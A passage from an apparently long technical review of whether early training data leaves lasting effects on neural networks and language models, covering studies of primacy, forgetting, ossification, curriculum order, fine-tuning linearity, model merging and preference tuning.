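The overlap fell as width grew, which suggests that the wide networks were still learning features and that spare capacity is a better explanation than laziness. In a lazy network, the hidden units barely change. Because both phases used the same kind of images, nearly the same units should then be the most active at the end of each phase, and the overlap should approach 1 as width grows. This evidence is indirect, since Harwani and Zheng did not force a wide network to reuse its early units to see whether the harm returned.

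The early harm may also have lasted only because of the later data. The second phase included new random labels, so training still favoured features that help with memorising. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these features would have survived a second phase containing only the real task.

### Other text first

The language models predicted text one byte at a time. Harwani and Zheng trained them on either English or one of four other sources (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of the run. In the second half, three of every four updates used English and the fourth used the other source. They repeated the comparison with two English collections, one of web text and one of simple stories.

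| Model | Width | Training steps | Bytes of text | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 1,088 | 18,000 | 0.29 billion | 2.9 |
| 500M | 2,432 | 54,000 | 0.88 billion | 1.8 |
| 1B | 3,456 | 86,000 | 1.41 billion | 1.4 |

Starting training with another source raised the final loss on English at all three model sizes. Harwani and Zheng conclude that larger models stay sensitive to early data when their training data grows with them, because the models still have too little capacity. This conclusion would match the counter-argument about size, but several features of the experiment make it weak evidence for that argument.

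The amount of text per weight fell by half from the smallest model to the largest, so the larger models had more capacity relative to their data. The harm still persisted, which in one respect makes the result more striking. But probably none of the models was short of capacity. They received between 1.4 and 2.9 bytes of text per weight, while the rule of 20 tokens per weight corresponds to roughly 80 bytes if a token averages four bytes. They may have been undertrained. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely sufficient for convergence, but at a constant learning rate a loss curve can flatten long before the model has learned what it can.

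The experiment also didn't train language models of different sizes on the same amount of data, so we can't tell whether the effect persisted because larger models got more data. It might have persisted anyway, since text and image labels differ in many ways. Training the 1B model on the 100M model's 0.29 billion bytes would not settle this by itself, because the run would be so short, but training models across a grid of sizes and amounts of data could.

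Every model had seven layers and a learning rate of 0.00015. Fixing the depth isolates the effect of width, which helps test the theory. However, under ordinary scaling the best learning rate usually falls as networks widen, so this rate may have suited some sizes better than others. Since a large learning rate can erase traces of early training, differences between sizes could partly reflect how well the rate suited each one.

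### How much English each model saw

A more serious problem is that the two histories contain different amounts of English. The table also includes Exposure Therapy, a remedy Harwani and Zheng designed to give a model some of its later data early. At each step of both phases, it has a 30% chance of replacing the scheduled batch with one from a fixed tenth of the English corpus.

| Training history | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
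|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56.25% |

The models that started with English had 2.3 times as many English updates as those that started with something else. If the part of the loss due to limited data falls as D^−0.3, where D is the amount of English, this difference alone would make that part about 29% higher in the models that started with something else. The comparison therefore mixes path-dependence with a change in the total training data. Primacy sensitivity removes the difference in totals only if training reaches its limit, which is plausible for the small image classifiers but much less so for a model with a billion weights and 1.4 billion bytes of text.

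Exposure Therapy lowered the English loss in every condition at all three sizes. It also lowered the loss on an equal mix of English and the other source, which Harwani and Zheng interpret as a more efficient use of capacity. But Exposure Therapy also raised the number of English updates by half and brought the overall mixture closer to the equal mix used in the test. On both measures, the three histories rank in the order one would predict from their overall mixtures.

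One additional experiment suggests that the totals are not the whole explanation. Harwani and Zheng reversed the order, training 100M models on English first, and removed English from the second phase. Exposure Therapy then raised the share of updates on the later source from 50% to 65%. The loss hardly changed on code and mathematics but improved on German and Finnish. Early exposure may matter more when the two sources have little in common, although the extra updates would also help more with a language that training on English does little to teach.

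The same reversal with English mixed into the second phase gave results similar to the main experiment's at all three model sizes. Randomly shuffling the second phase also gave similar results in 100M models. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on starting with code or on the fixed pattern of every fourth update. However, none of these checks compared models that saw equal amounts of each source in different orders.

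The exposure needed seems to fall as models grow. In transformers that classified short texts on three datasets, Harwani and Zheng looked for the lowest rate of exposure that recovered 90% of the accuracy of a model trained on the target data first. The smallest models needed 20% to 30%, and the larger ones needed little or none. Together with the image classifier results, this is reasonable evidence that misleading early data harms larger models less on a fixed task.

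### Width and forgetting

Many more experiments have measured how size affects forgetting, the loss of performance on old material during later training. This differs from failing to learn new material because a network that forgets has kept too little from its early data, not been influenced too much by it. If larger networks forget less, then early training has a more lasting effect on them, even if that effect does no harm.

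In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021), networks learned a series of tasks without returning to earlier ones. One series had five tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated to a different angle. The other divided the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 tasks.

| Tasks | Width | Accuracy just after learning each task | Average forgetting |
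|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 points |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.1% | 37.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 points |

The wider networks forgot less and also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not retain earlier tasks by failing to learn new ones. Adding layers had no benefit and sometimes increased forgetting.

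Mirzadeh and colleagues link the effect of width to the angle between the two tasks' gradients. A small gradient step on task 2 with learning rate η changes the loss on task 1 by about −η g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tasks. If the gradients are at right angles, the step doesn't change the task 1 loss to first order. In wider networks, the two gradients were closer to right angles.

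Mirzadeh and colleagues show that capacity alone can't account for forgetting. They compare a linear model with a two-layer network that has no nonlinear activation function. Both can represent exactly the same functions, but Mirzadeh and colleagues constructed two tasks for which the linear model forgets nothing, while the two-layer network may forget.

The infinitely wide linear network from the discussion of μP shows how this can happen. Suppose it first learns to output 1 on the input (1, 0), then trains only on (0, 1), also with a target of 1. In the lazy version, the second phase leaves the first output at exactly 1, because the inputs are at right angles. In the feature-learning version, the equations imply that the first output rises to about 1.07 even at infinite width, because both inputs use the same output weights and the network increases those weights to fit the second target.

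### When width stops helping

An earlier study, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), had found almost no effect of width on forgetting in three types of image network trained on two halves of CIFAR-10. One difference is that its networks trained for 30 epochs per task and fitted the training images perfectly, while those of Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, later repeated the comparison by width with longer training, and the benefit of width disappeared.

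*The Importance of Being Lazy* explains the disagreement by separating width from the strength of feature learning. Its experiments trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, split into a series of tasks, and measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy on each old task. Wider networks forgot less under the scaling that leads to lazy training, but under μP the curves for wide networks almost coincided and width did not reduce forgetting. Longer training moves the tangent kernel further, so it can take a network out of the lazy regime even when the scaling favours lazy training.

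The study then varied a constant γ₀ that sets the strength of feature learning, with values near 0 giving lazy training and 1 giving full μP. Below a certain strength, features barely moved, forgetting was low, and wider networks forgot even less. Above that strength, features moved much more, forgetting rose steeply, and greater width no longer reduced it. The sharpness of the change may be partly an artefact, because the learning rate rose with the square of γ₀ and may have become too high.

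Lazy networks, however, learned each new task less well. Average accuracy over all tasks was highest at γ₀ of about 0.1, and this optimum stayed the same as width increased. But when all the data was available together, more feature learning always helped. So a scaling chosen for ordinary training may work poorly when data arrives in stages.

These results support the lazy-training prediction that laziness protects old learning from new data, but width provides that protection only if it makes the network lazier. The results do not establish how early tasks affect the learning of later ones. Accuracy just after each task measures how well a network learned it, but measuring the effect of earlier tasks would also require a fresh network trained on that task alone.

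Wenger and colleagues also tested directly whether wide networks are close to linear. They used a condition that limits how much the gradients of the outputs may change within the distance the weights might travel. The condition requires their measure to stay below 0.5, but even a shallow network with 16 training examples exceeded 0.5 at a width of 10 million. In a wide residual network, the measure was many orders of magnitude too high, and it rose as the number of training images increased.

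The condition is sufficient for fast training by a particular method, so failing it doesn't prove that the networks were far from linear in practice. The trend with dataset size is more informative, because we would expect it if the counter-argument were correct.

### Forgetting after pretraining

Size seems to reduce forgetting more consistently when a model has already trained on a broad dataset. Ramasesh and others reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less, but that larger models trained from scratch do not. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) notes their suggested explanation, that the internal representations of different material are closer to perpendicular in larger models.

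*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) also found that larger models and models pretrained on more diverse text forgot less when trained on sequences of 5 and 15 diverse language tasks. Pretrained models were still more prone to forgetting on diverse tasks than on similar ones, so pretraining did not eliminate forgetting.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* reproduced the interaction between size and pretraining without a separate pretraining stage. It divided 200 classes of photographs into tasks of different sizes. When each task had 40 classes, a network with strong feature learning formed its features during the first task and hardly changed them afterward. Wider networks forgot less in this case, even though they had learned features freely at the start.

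A network can therefore be far from lazy over its whole history but nearly lazy in its later phases. This helps it remember earlier tasks, but the first dataset then determines the features available for all later training. Keeping those features helps if they suit the later tasks but can do harm if they do not, as with early training on blurred images.

### Competition for units

Forgetting can also cause a failure to learn if a model sees a task only rarely and forgets it between examples. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism in a model where several linear tasks share a hidden layer of width N. If task k appears with frequency π_k and its feature j has strength λ_kj, that feature is worth

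u_kj = π_k λ_kj

to the overall loss. The best network keeps the N features with the highest values of u.

For example, suppose that a common task makes up 99% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and that a rare task makes up 1% and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature is worth 0.01, which falls between the ninth common feature (0.0122) and the tenth (0.0099), so a network needs at least ten units to learn the rare task. A network with nine units could represent the rare task, but only by dropping a more valuable common feature.

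In this model, if the mixture of tasks stays constant and training lasts long enough, the result doesn't normally depend on what the network learned first, because the best set of features is the only stable one. Larger networks can therefore learn more than small ones without being any less path-dependent. This mechanism alone can't explain the results for Harwani and Zheng's narrow classifiers, which could learn the real task well if they were trained on it first.

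Huang and colleagues tested the effect of timing by withholding the rare task for G steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. At every width, networks retained less of the rare task at the end of training when the gaps were longer, but retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks. Training on the common tasks overwrote what narrow networks had learned from each batch before the next one arrived, whereas wide networks kept part of it and built on it.

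This is the cleanest evidence that size can reduce order dependence, because only the timing of the examples changed, but it comes from a simplified network. Huang and colleagues also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted examples of new tasks. One task was comparing two tokens according to an invented ranking. They inserted the same number of examples at intervals of up to 100 batches, and the model's loss on the task was higher at the longest intervals.

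The gradients differed between model sizes in a similar way. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task. A cosine of 0 means the text neither helps nor harms the task. In a model with 20 million weights, the cosine varied widely between batches, at 0.10 ± 0.09. In a model with 1 billion weights, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. The measurement covers only selected units in the first layer, where the models performed most of the comparison.

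Interference from ordinary text thus seems to weaken as models grow, at least for small, artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained far past the compute-optimal amount of data. Longer training matters because it may use up the spare capacity that a larger model would otherwise have.

### Ossification

Pretraining usually reduces the data needed for later training, but it can also make a small model perform worse than one trained from random weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues called this ossification in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on English text.

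They measured the benefit of pretraining by the amount of extra code that a randomly initialised model would need to reach the same loss. When code was scarce, this amount followed

D_T = k D_F^0.18 N^0.38,

where D_F is the amount of code used for fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. A tenfold larger model gains about 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. The benefit per character of code falls as the amount of code grows, since D_T rises much more slowly than D_F.

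Pretraining hurt the smallest models once code was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of code, models with 1 million weights reached a lower loss when trained from random weights than when pretrained. To test whether more training would close the gap, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much code was needed to come within 1% of the best possible loss at each model size. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, the small pretrained models still had a higher loss than those trained from random weights.

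Like the harm from starting with half the images, this is a failure to learn new material, because the comparison covers only the loss on code. Hernandez and colleagues did not tune the fine-tuning settings thoroughly, so a higher learning rate or another change might have let the models recover.

The experiment can't establish that large models don't ossify. A larger model needs more code to reach the plentiful regime, and the largest models never had enough for a fair test. They also had far less pretraining for their size. The English dataset contained 24 billion characters, which is 24,000 per weight for a model with 1 million weights and 240 per weight for one with 100 million. Hernandez and colleagues say that large models might behave differently with plentiful data.

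A later experiment on forgetting suggests that this ratio matters. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a small transformer on English and Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish alone. To protect the old knowledge, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. This nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had capacity left, but a model pretrained close to saturation could not learn new information without overwriting the old.

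If saturation is the cause, a small model trained on trillions of tokens may ossify while a model 100 times larger trained on the same data does not. A large model trained on proportionately more data could ossify too. Ossification would depend on how much of the model's capacity earlier training has used, which tokens per weight measures only roughly.

### Data order in small and larger language models

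*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* avoided the problem of unequal data by training every model on the same 300 billion tokens. The models had 14 million to 410 million weights, and the text was either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The study then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical.

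The study lists final accuracy on five kinds of sentence. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four orders.

| Kind of sentence | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object | 12.2 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Causative verbs | 8.0 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Phrases such as "at least" | 35.6 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
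| Scope of "only" | 10.9 | 13.5 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 14.7 |
| Omitted nouns | 7.3 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Average | 14.8 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

The average gap at 410M is about a third of the gap at 70M, though the decline isn't steady. No order was consistently best. For instance, sorting by verb variety helped small models with questions about an object, while sorting by word frequency often hurt them on phrases such as "at least".

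The gaps reflect the effect of the seed as well as the effect of order. Even if order had no effect, the best and worst of four runs would differ by about twice the standard deviation between seeds, so a standard deviation of 3.3 points would be enough to produce the average gap at 410M. The study also selected these kinds of sentence because the orders differed on them, so the gaps are larger than they would be for a random selection.

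Reversing the sort by verb variety gives a more direct check of this order's effect. In a model with 31 million weights, the reversal removed the sort's advantage in average accuracy on eight other tests late in training. The direction of the sort therefore seems to matter, but the reason is unclear because sorting the text by these scores also sorts it by source. Code or medical abstracts, for example, may be concentrated in one part of the run.

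Every model in the table trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller models received more tokens per weight, about 21,400 for the 14M model compared with 730 for the 410M model. In the smallest models, the differences in training stability appeared late, when the loss under random shuffling began to rise again. After 10 billion tokens, the 14M model had received about 710 tokens per weight, almost the same as the 410M model at the end of training, and the loss curves for the different orders also looked similar then. The apparent effect of size on stability could therefore be an effect of how long each model trained relative to its size.

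## Traces of earlier training in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning resembles the lazy regime more closely than anything else developers do with large networks, because the model starts near a solution, the dataset is small compared with the number of weights, and the run is short. If linearity removes path-dependence in any practical setting, it is most likely to do so in fine-tuning.

### When a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning

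The quantity κ from Chizat and colleagues is small when a network starts with little error. A randomly initialised network needs a special output scale to make κ small, but a pretrained model may already be close to the right answers.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). The theorem concerns fine-tuning with a prompt that rewrites the new task as the pretraining task. To classify a film review, for example, one adds "It was" and a blank, then compares the probabilities the model gives to "great" and "terrible". The theorem assumes that the error on the prompted task vanishes as the pretrained network gets wider. In that limit, the linearised model predicts how the outputs change, and the gradients that make up the tangent kernel do not change during fine-tuning.

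So size could make fine-tuning lazy even if pretraining was not. More pretraining data might also do so, because a better starting model leaves less error for fine-tuning to remove. In the counter-argument, more data has the opposite effect, but the claim here concerns only the fine-tuning stage. The assumption is strong and can hold only for tasks that a suitable prompt makes similar to pretraining.

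Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They required a method using the fixed kernel to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel to stay below 2. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met these conditions. The thresholds are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand.

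The table gives accuracies with 64 examples per label and the Adam optimiser. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the improvement that the linearised model recovers.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearised model | Fine-tuned model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Sentiment (MR) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
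| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

Fine-tuning was thus nearly linear for sentiment and far from linear for implication between sentences, the task in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues used MNLI when they found that BERT models with equal accuracy had learned different rules. They trained a new classifier on top of BERT without a prompt, and the kernel describes fine-tuning less accurately when there is no prompt. At recognising duplicate questions, the fixed-kernel method scored 2.8 points below fine-tuning when both used a prompt and 16.4 points below when neither did.

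More fine-tuning data can also make the kernel description worse. On MNLI, the fixed-kernel method trailed ordinary fine-tuning by 6.2 points with 16 examples per label, 8.3 with 64 and 11.0 with 512. The largest of these samples is about 0.4% of the full MNLI training set. But on the task of classifying questions by type, the gap shrank from 24.3 points to 9.0 over the same range.

The learning rate also matters. The fixed kernel did well at sorting news by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear on that task. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the most accurate runs used a larger learning rate than the task required. The theory for Adam also covers only the early part of training, so it explains little about long fine-tuning runs.

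These experiments used a single model, so they cannot show whether linearity increases with size. A preliminary check compared the starting error signal in RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which is both deeper and wider.

Even perfectly linear fine-tuning would remove only some kinds of path-dependence. As the small linear example showed, order stops mattering only if training returns to all the data and continues to convergence. Developers often fine-tune in stages without returning to the earlier data, so the order of the stages could still matter. Linear fine-tuning also uses the features from pretraining and cannot build others, so those features would persist in full.

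### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning a model on examples, developers now commonly train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured how straight a path the weights take during this stage. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for.

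In the main reinforcement learning run, a straight line fitted to each weight's change during training typically had an R² near 0.8, and more than 70% of weights exceeded 0.7. R² was typically near 0.4 when the same base model was instead trained to imitate given answers (supervised fine-tuning). The reinforcement learning result held for three algorithms and for Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The log probabilities of individual output tokens also changed almost linearly.

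Fitting a line over time to a quantity that wanders at random, with no preferred direction, gives an average R² of about 0.44, so the right baseline for these figures is that value rather than zero. Against that baseline, the supervised runs show little sign of a steady direction, whereas the reinforcement learning runs clearly have one.

Weights that changed by more than 5% also had an average R² above 0.7, so small weight changes probably don't explain the straight paths. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent or starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the reward. A whole answer gets one reward, so training penalizes good steps in failed solutions and reinforces bad steps in successful ones. This noise obscures rare patterns, and only frequent ones move the weights in a consistent direction.

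To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning. Token-level noise raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582, and sequence-level noise raised it to 0.568. As they increased the noise further, R² peaked and then fell. This supports their explanation for part of the effect, but the noisy supervised runs were still far less linear than the reinforcement learning runs.

They also proved that, under lazy training, the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start. The proof explains why the direction would be constant under lazy training, but it assumes that regime and so is not evidence that the models were in it.

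The regularity is strong enough to predict later weights. Given weights W₀ and W₁ from steps t₀ and t₁, the predicted weights at a later step t are

W₀ + [(t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)](W₁ − W₀).

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300. Performance on a set of competition mathematics problems peaked when they extrapolated to step 900, then declined. They also alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, the model matched the accuracy that ordinary training reached after 1,100.

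The lazy-training theorems concern networks whose output is nearly linear in the weights, and a straight path through weight space does not guarantee this. Suppose a network computes the product ab, and both weights grow from zero by 1 per unit of time. The path is straight, but the output grows as the square of time and the tangent kernel changes throughout. Wang and colleagues found that the corresponding squared term was very small in a representative layer of one language model, so these models may be closer to linear than the example, though the tangent kernel was not measured.

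They also did not change the order of the problems. If each update mostly repeats the same average direction, reshuffling the problems should have little effect. But that direction depends on the answers the model can already produce, and so on its earlier training. Two models with different pretraining could each move in a straight line and end up in different places. The results also offer little support for an effect of size, because training was already strongly linear at 1.5 billion weights and the proposed cause is noise rather than width.

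### Merging separately tuned models

Another way to look for interference between training stages is to run them separately and combine the results. Developers fine-tune copies of one base model, each on a different task, and then average their weights. If the updates do not interfere, the merged model should do well on all the tasks.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, tested this with PaLM-2 models of 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They took two versions of each base model, one already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each version on each of eight kinds of task. They merged the resulting 64 specialists in groups of two to eight, using four methods. They then divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the specialist for that task, so 1 means that the merged model did as well as the specialist.

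Larger models merged better, with few exceptions. At 64 billion weights, the merged instruction-tuned models did nearly as well as the specialists, and simple averaging worked about as well as methods designed to resolve conflicts between updates. Merges of more than six large instruction-tuned specialists did better on kinds of task not used in training than one model trained on all eight tasks.

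The earlier training of the base model also had a large effect. With one of the methods and 8 billion weights, the results were:

| Base model | Score with two specialists | Score with eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Also trained on instructions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

So one additional stage of training greatly reduced the performance lost in merging models of the same size. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning separates the weights' roles in different tasks. Part of the difference may simply reflect the base models' own scores. If a base model already scores 0.8 on this scale, a merge that keeps nothing the specialists learned would still score 0.8.

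Let a and b be the changes to the weights from fine-tuning on tasks A and B separately, starting from base weights θ₀. Merging the two models by adding both changes gives θ₀ + a + b. Training on one task after the other gives the same result if the second change does not depend on the first. For one small gradient step on each task, the earlier two-step formula shows that training in sequence adds η²H_B g_A to θ₀ + a + b when A comes first and η²H_A g_B when B comes first.

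The merged model leaves out both terms. If both are negligible, merging works and order does not matter. But a good score for the merged model shows only that leaving them out did little harm to performance on the tested tasks.

A linear model with two weights shows how merging can succeed even when the order of training matters. The weights start at (0, 0). Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 0), and task B is to output 1 on (1, 1). Training on A alone gives the weights (1, 0), and training on B alone gives (0.5, 0.5). Their average, (0.75, 0.25), outputs 0.75 on A and 1 on B, so the merged model is correct on both tasks if any positive output counts as correct.

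Learning A and then B gives the weights (1, 0), because after learning A the model already outputs 1 on B. Learning B and then A gives (1, 0.5). Both models classify A and B correctly, but on a new input, (−1, 4), the first outputs −1 and the second outputs 1. This difference would not have shown up in the merged score or in the scores on the two tasks.

Merging can also fail when the order of training doesn't matter. If A and B are the same task, order cannot matter, but adding both changes in full would move the weights twice as far as necessary. Averaging the changes avoids this failure. Merging and commuting are therefore related, but neither guarantees the other.

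Yadav and colleagues suspect that the choice of merging method matters less at large sizes because the specialist models have far more weights than the limited fine-tuning data requires. The theorems on wide networks similarly assume that the model grows while the dataset stays fixed. The experiments do not show whether merging would still get easier if the fine-tuning data grew with the model.

### Telling which data came first

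*Commutator Memory* tests for order dependence more directly because it compares two models trained on the same data in different orders. Its 92% success rate at identifying the order comes from models that took only one step of plain gradient descent on each of two sources of text.

| Model | Correct assignments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 14 of 18 | 55% to 91% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 16 of 18 | 67% to 97% |
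| Qwen, 4 billion weights | 18 of 18 | 82% to 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 18 of 18 | 82% to 100% |

Accuracy was higher in the larger models, but they also differed in learning rate and numerical precision, and the intervals overlap. These results don't show that order dependence increases with size, but they also give no evidence that it disappears.

The test also requires more information than an investigator would usually have, namely the base model, both candidate sources and both finished models. With only one finished model, accuracy was 77.8% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model and about chance for the other three. An outsider who has only one ordinary fine-tuned model could not use this method to reconstruct its history.

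The effect on the loss was often tiny. In one set of 90 trials with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two orders differed by more than 0.0001 in held-out loss in only 28. The differences were also concentrated in a few tokens, so average loss can hide them. When the sources were code and legal text, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the training weight of the ten tokens that contributed most to the difference in loss shrank that difference by a median of 32%. Doing the same to comparable tokens with no predicted effect hardly changed it.

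To see whether the trace lasts, Sweeney gave both models the same further training on a third source and measured how much of their difference still lay along the direction that the order formula predicts. The percentages below are medians over the 18 of 20 runs that began with a difference in the predicted direction.

| Further updates | Runs still pointing in the predicted direction | Share of the original trace remaining |
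|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 of 20 | 27% |
| 8 | 14 of 20 | 14% |
| 16 | 13 of 20 | 7% |

The direction after 16 updates is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, since guessing would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. The remaining share roughly halves each time the number of updates doubles. If that continued, less than 1% would remain after 160 updates. *Commutator Memory* therefore provides good evidence of order dependence but little evidence that it persists, although the models could still differ in directions the experiment did not measure.

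*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on several datasets about different entities, one after another. It looks for traces of that order in a model's activations, the values its units compute as it processes text. According to *Commutator Memory*, a linear probe, which classifies inputs using a weighted sum of the activations, could tell entities in early datasets from those in later ones. The researchers could also train the model itself to report the stage at which it had learned about an entity.

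This trace is readable from a single finished model, so in that respect it is stronger evidence than the comparison of weights. If the datasets are similar in size and content, it also shows the order of the data and not just the amount. But the activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers. The trace may reflect how much the model has forgotten about each dataset, in which case it would probably change with further training.

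### A detour in preference tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. For one pair, the loss is

−log[1/(1 + e^(−βm))],

where m measures how far training has raised the log probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, asked whether a period at a higher β has effects that remain after β returns to its original value.

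The experiment used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and five seeds. One path was 200 steps of training with β = 0.01. The other was 200 steps with β = 0.02 followed by 200 steps with β = 0.01. Pollanen scored the models by the log probability they gave to correct answers relative to incorrect ones, so a positive score means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability.

| Test | Direct path | With the detour | p-value, paired t-test |
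|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The average score was lower after the detour on all three tests, but five seeds are too few for a firm conclusion. A second test of the logic result, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave p = 0.0625, which is the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, so it could not have fallen below 0.05. None of the t-tests would be significant after a simple correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

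The tests were also small, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. Results varied considerably between seeds. In the study's main series of runs, the first seed scored +0.04 on logic at β = 0.01, compared with the average of +0.29 for the direct path.

A more basic problem is that the detour doubled the amount of training, so the lower scores could come from the extra 200 steps, whatever value of β they used. A run of 400 steps with β = 0.01 throughout would settle this. Running 200 steps at each value, in both orders, would test the effect of order specifically, although those runs would end at different values of β.

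Pollanen calls a larger β stronger alignment pressure, which is open to dispute. A larger β multiplies the gradient at the start, where m is zero, but it also lets the model reach the same loss with a smaller m, so developers usually regard it as keeping the model closer to its starting point. This dispute doesn't affect whether the path matters, but it makes it harder to say what kind of detour caused the harm.

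If the result holds when the models compared have had the same amount of training, it would show that 200 steps at the final setting do not erase the effects of the previous 200 steps. A longer final phase might still erase them, much as further training weakened the trace in Sweeney's experiment.

### Harm from very long pretraining

Kirk conjectured from BERT and RoBERTa that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent, but it might also make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and others found that longer pretraining does not always produce a better model after fine-tuning. They called this failure catastrophic overtraining and found it in several pretrained models of different sizes and architectures.

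The theory predicts that the harm is most severe when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly aligned. It may then be unavoidable, even if the developer limits how much fine-tuning changes the model.

Longer pretraining can improve a model but make it a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has to move the weights by a distance d, which raises the loss on the original text by ½hd², where h is the curvature of the loss. Suppose also that longer pretraining reduces the loss on that text from 2.00 to 1.98 before fine-tuning, but raises h from 1 to 2. If d is the same for both models and greater than 0.2, the model pretrained for longer will have the higher loss on the original text after fine-tuning.

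| Distance moved in fine-tuning | Loss after shorter pretraining | Loss after longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.005 | 1.990 |
| 0.3 | 2.045 | 2.070 |

The longer-trained model is better if fine-tuning needs only a small change and worse if it needs a large one, as a poorly aligned task would. The numbers are invented, but they match the study's description of overtrained models as more fragile when something alters their weights.

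The results of this work show that more pretraining data can leave a model worse prepared for the fine-tuning data. They do not show order dependence, because the main variable is the length of pretraining. To isolate order, an experiment would have to mix the fine-tuning examples into pretraining for some models and save them until the end for others, with the same total data for both groups.

The effect of model size depends on how much data the larger models receive. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* predicts that shrinking models to make them cheaper to run will probably worsen the harm from overtraining. The evidence on ossification also suggested that small models suffer when their pretraining is very long for their size. At a fixed number of tokens, a larger model may therefore be easier to fine-tune, but this advantage could disappear if developers increase the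 data along with the model.

### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Fine-tuning may also change a model's behaviour without erasing what it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and others, 2024) reports that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. On its face, this is evidence against the claim that early training matters less as networks grow.

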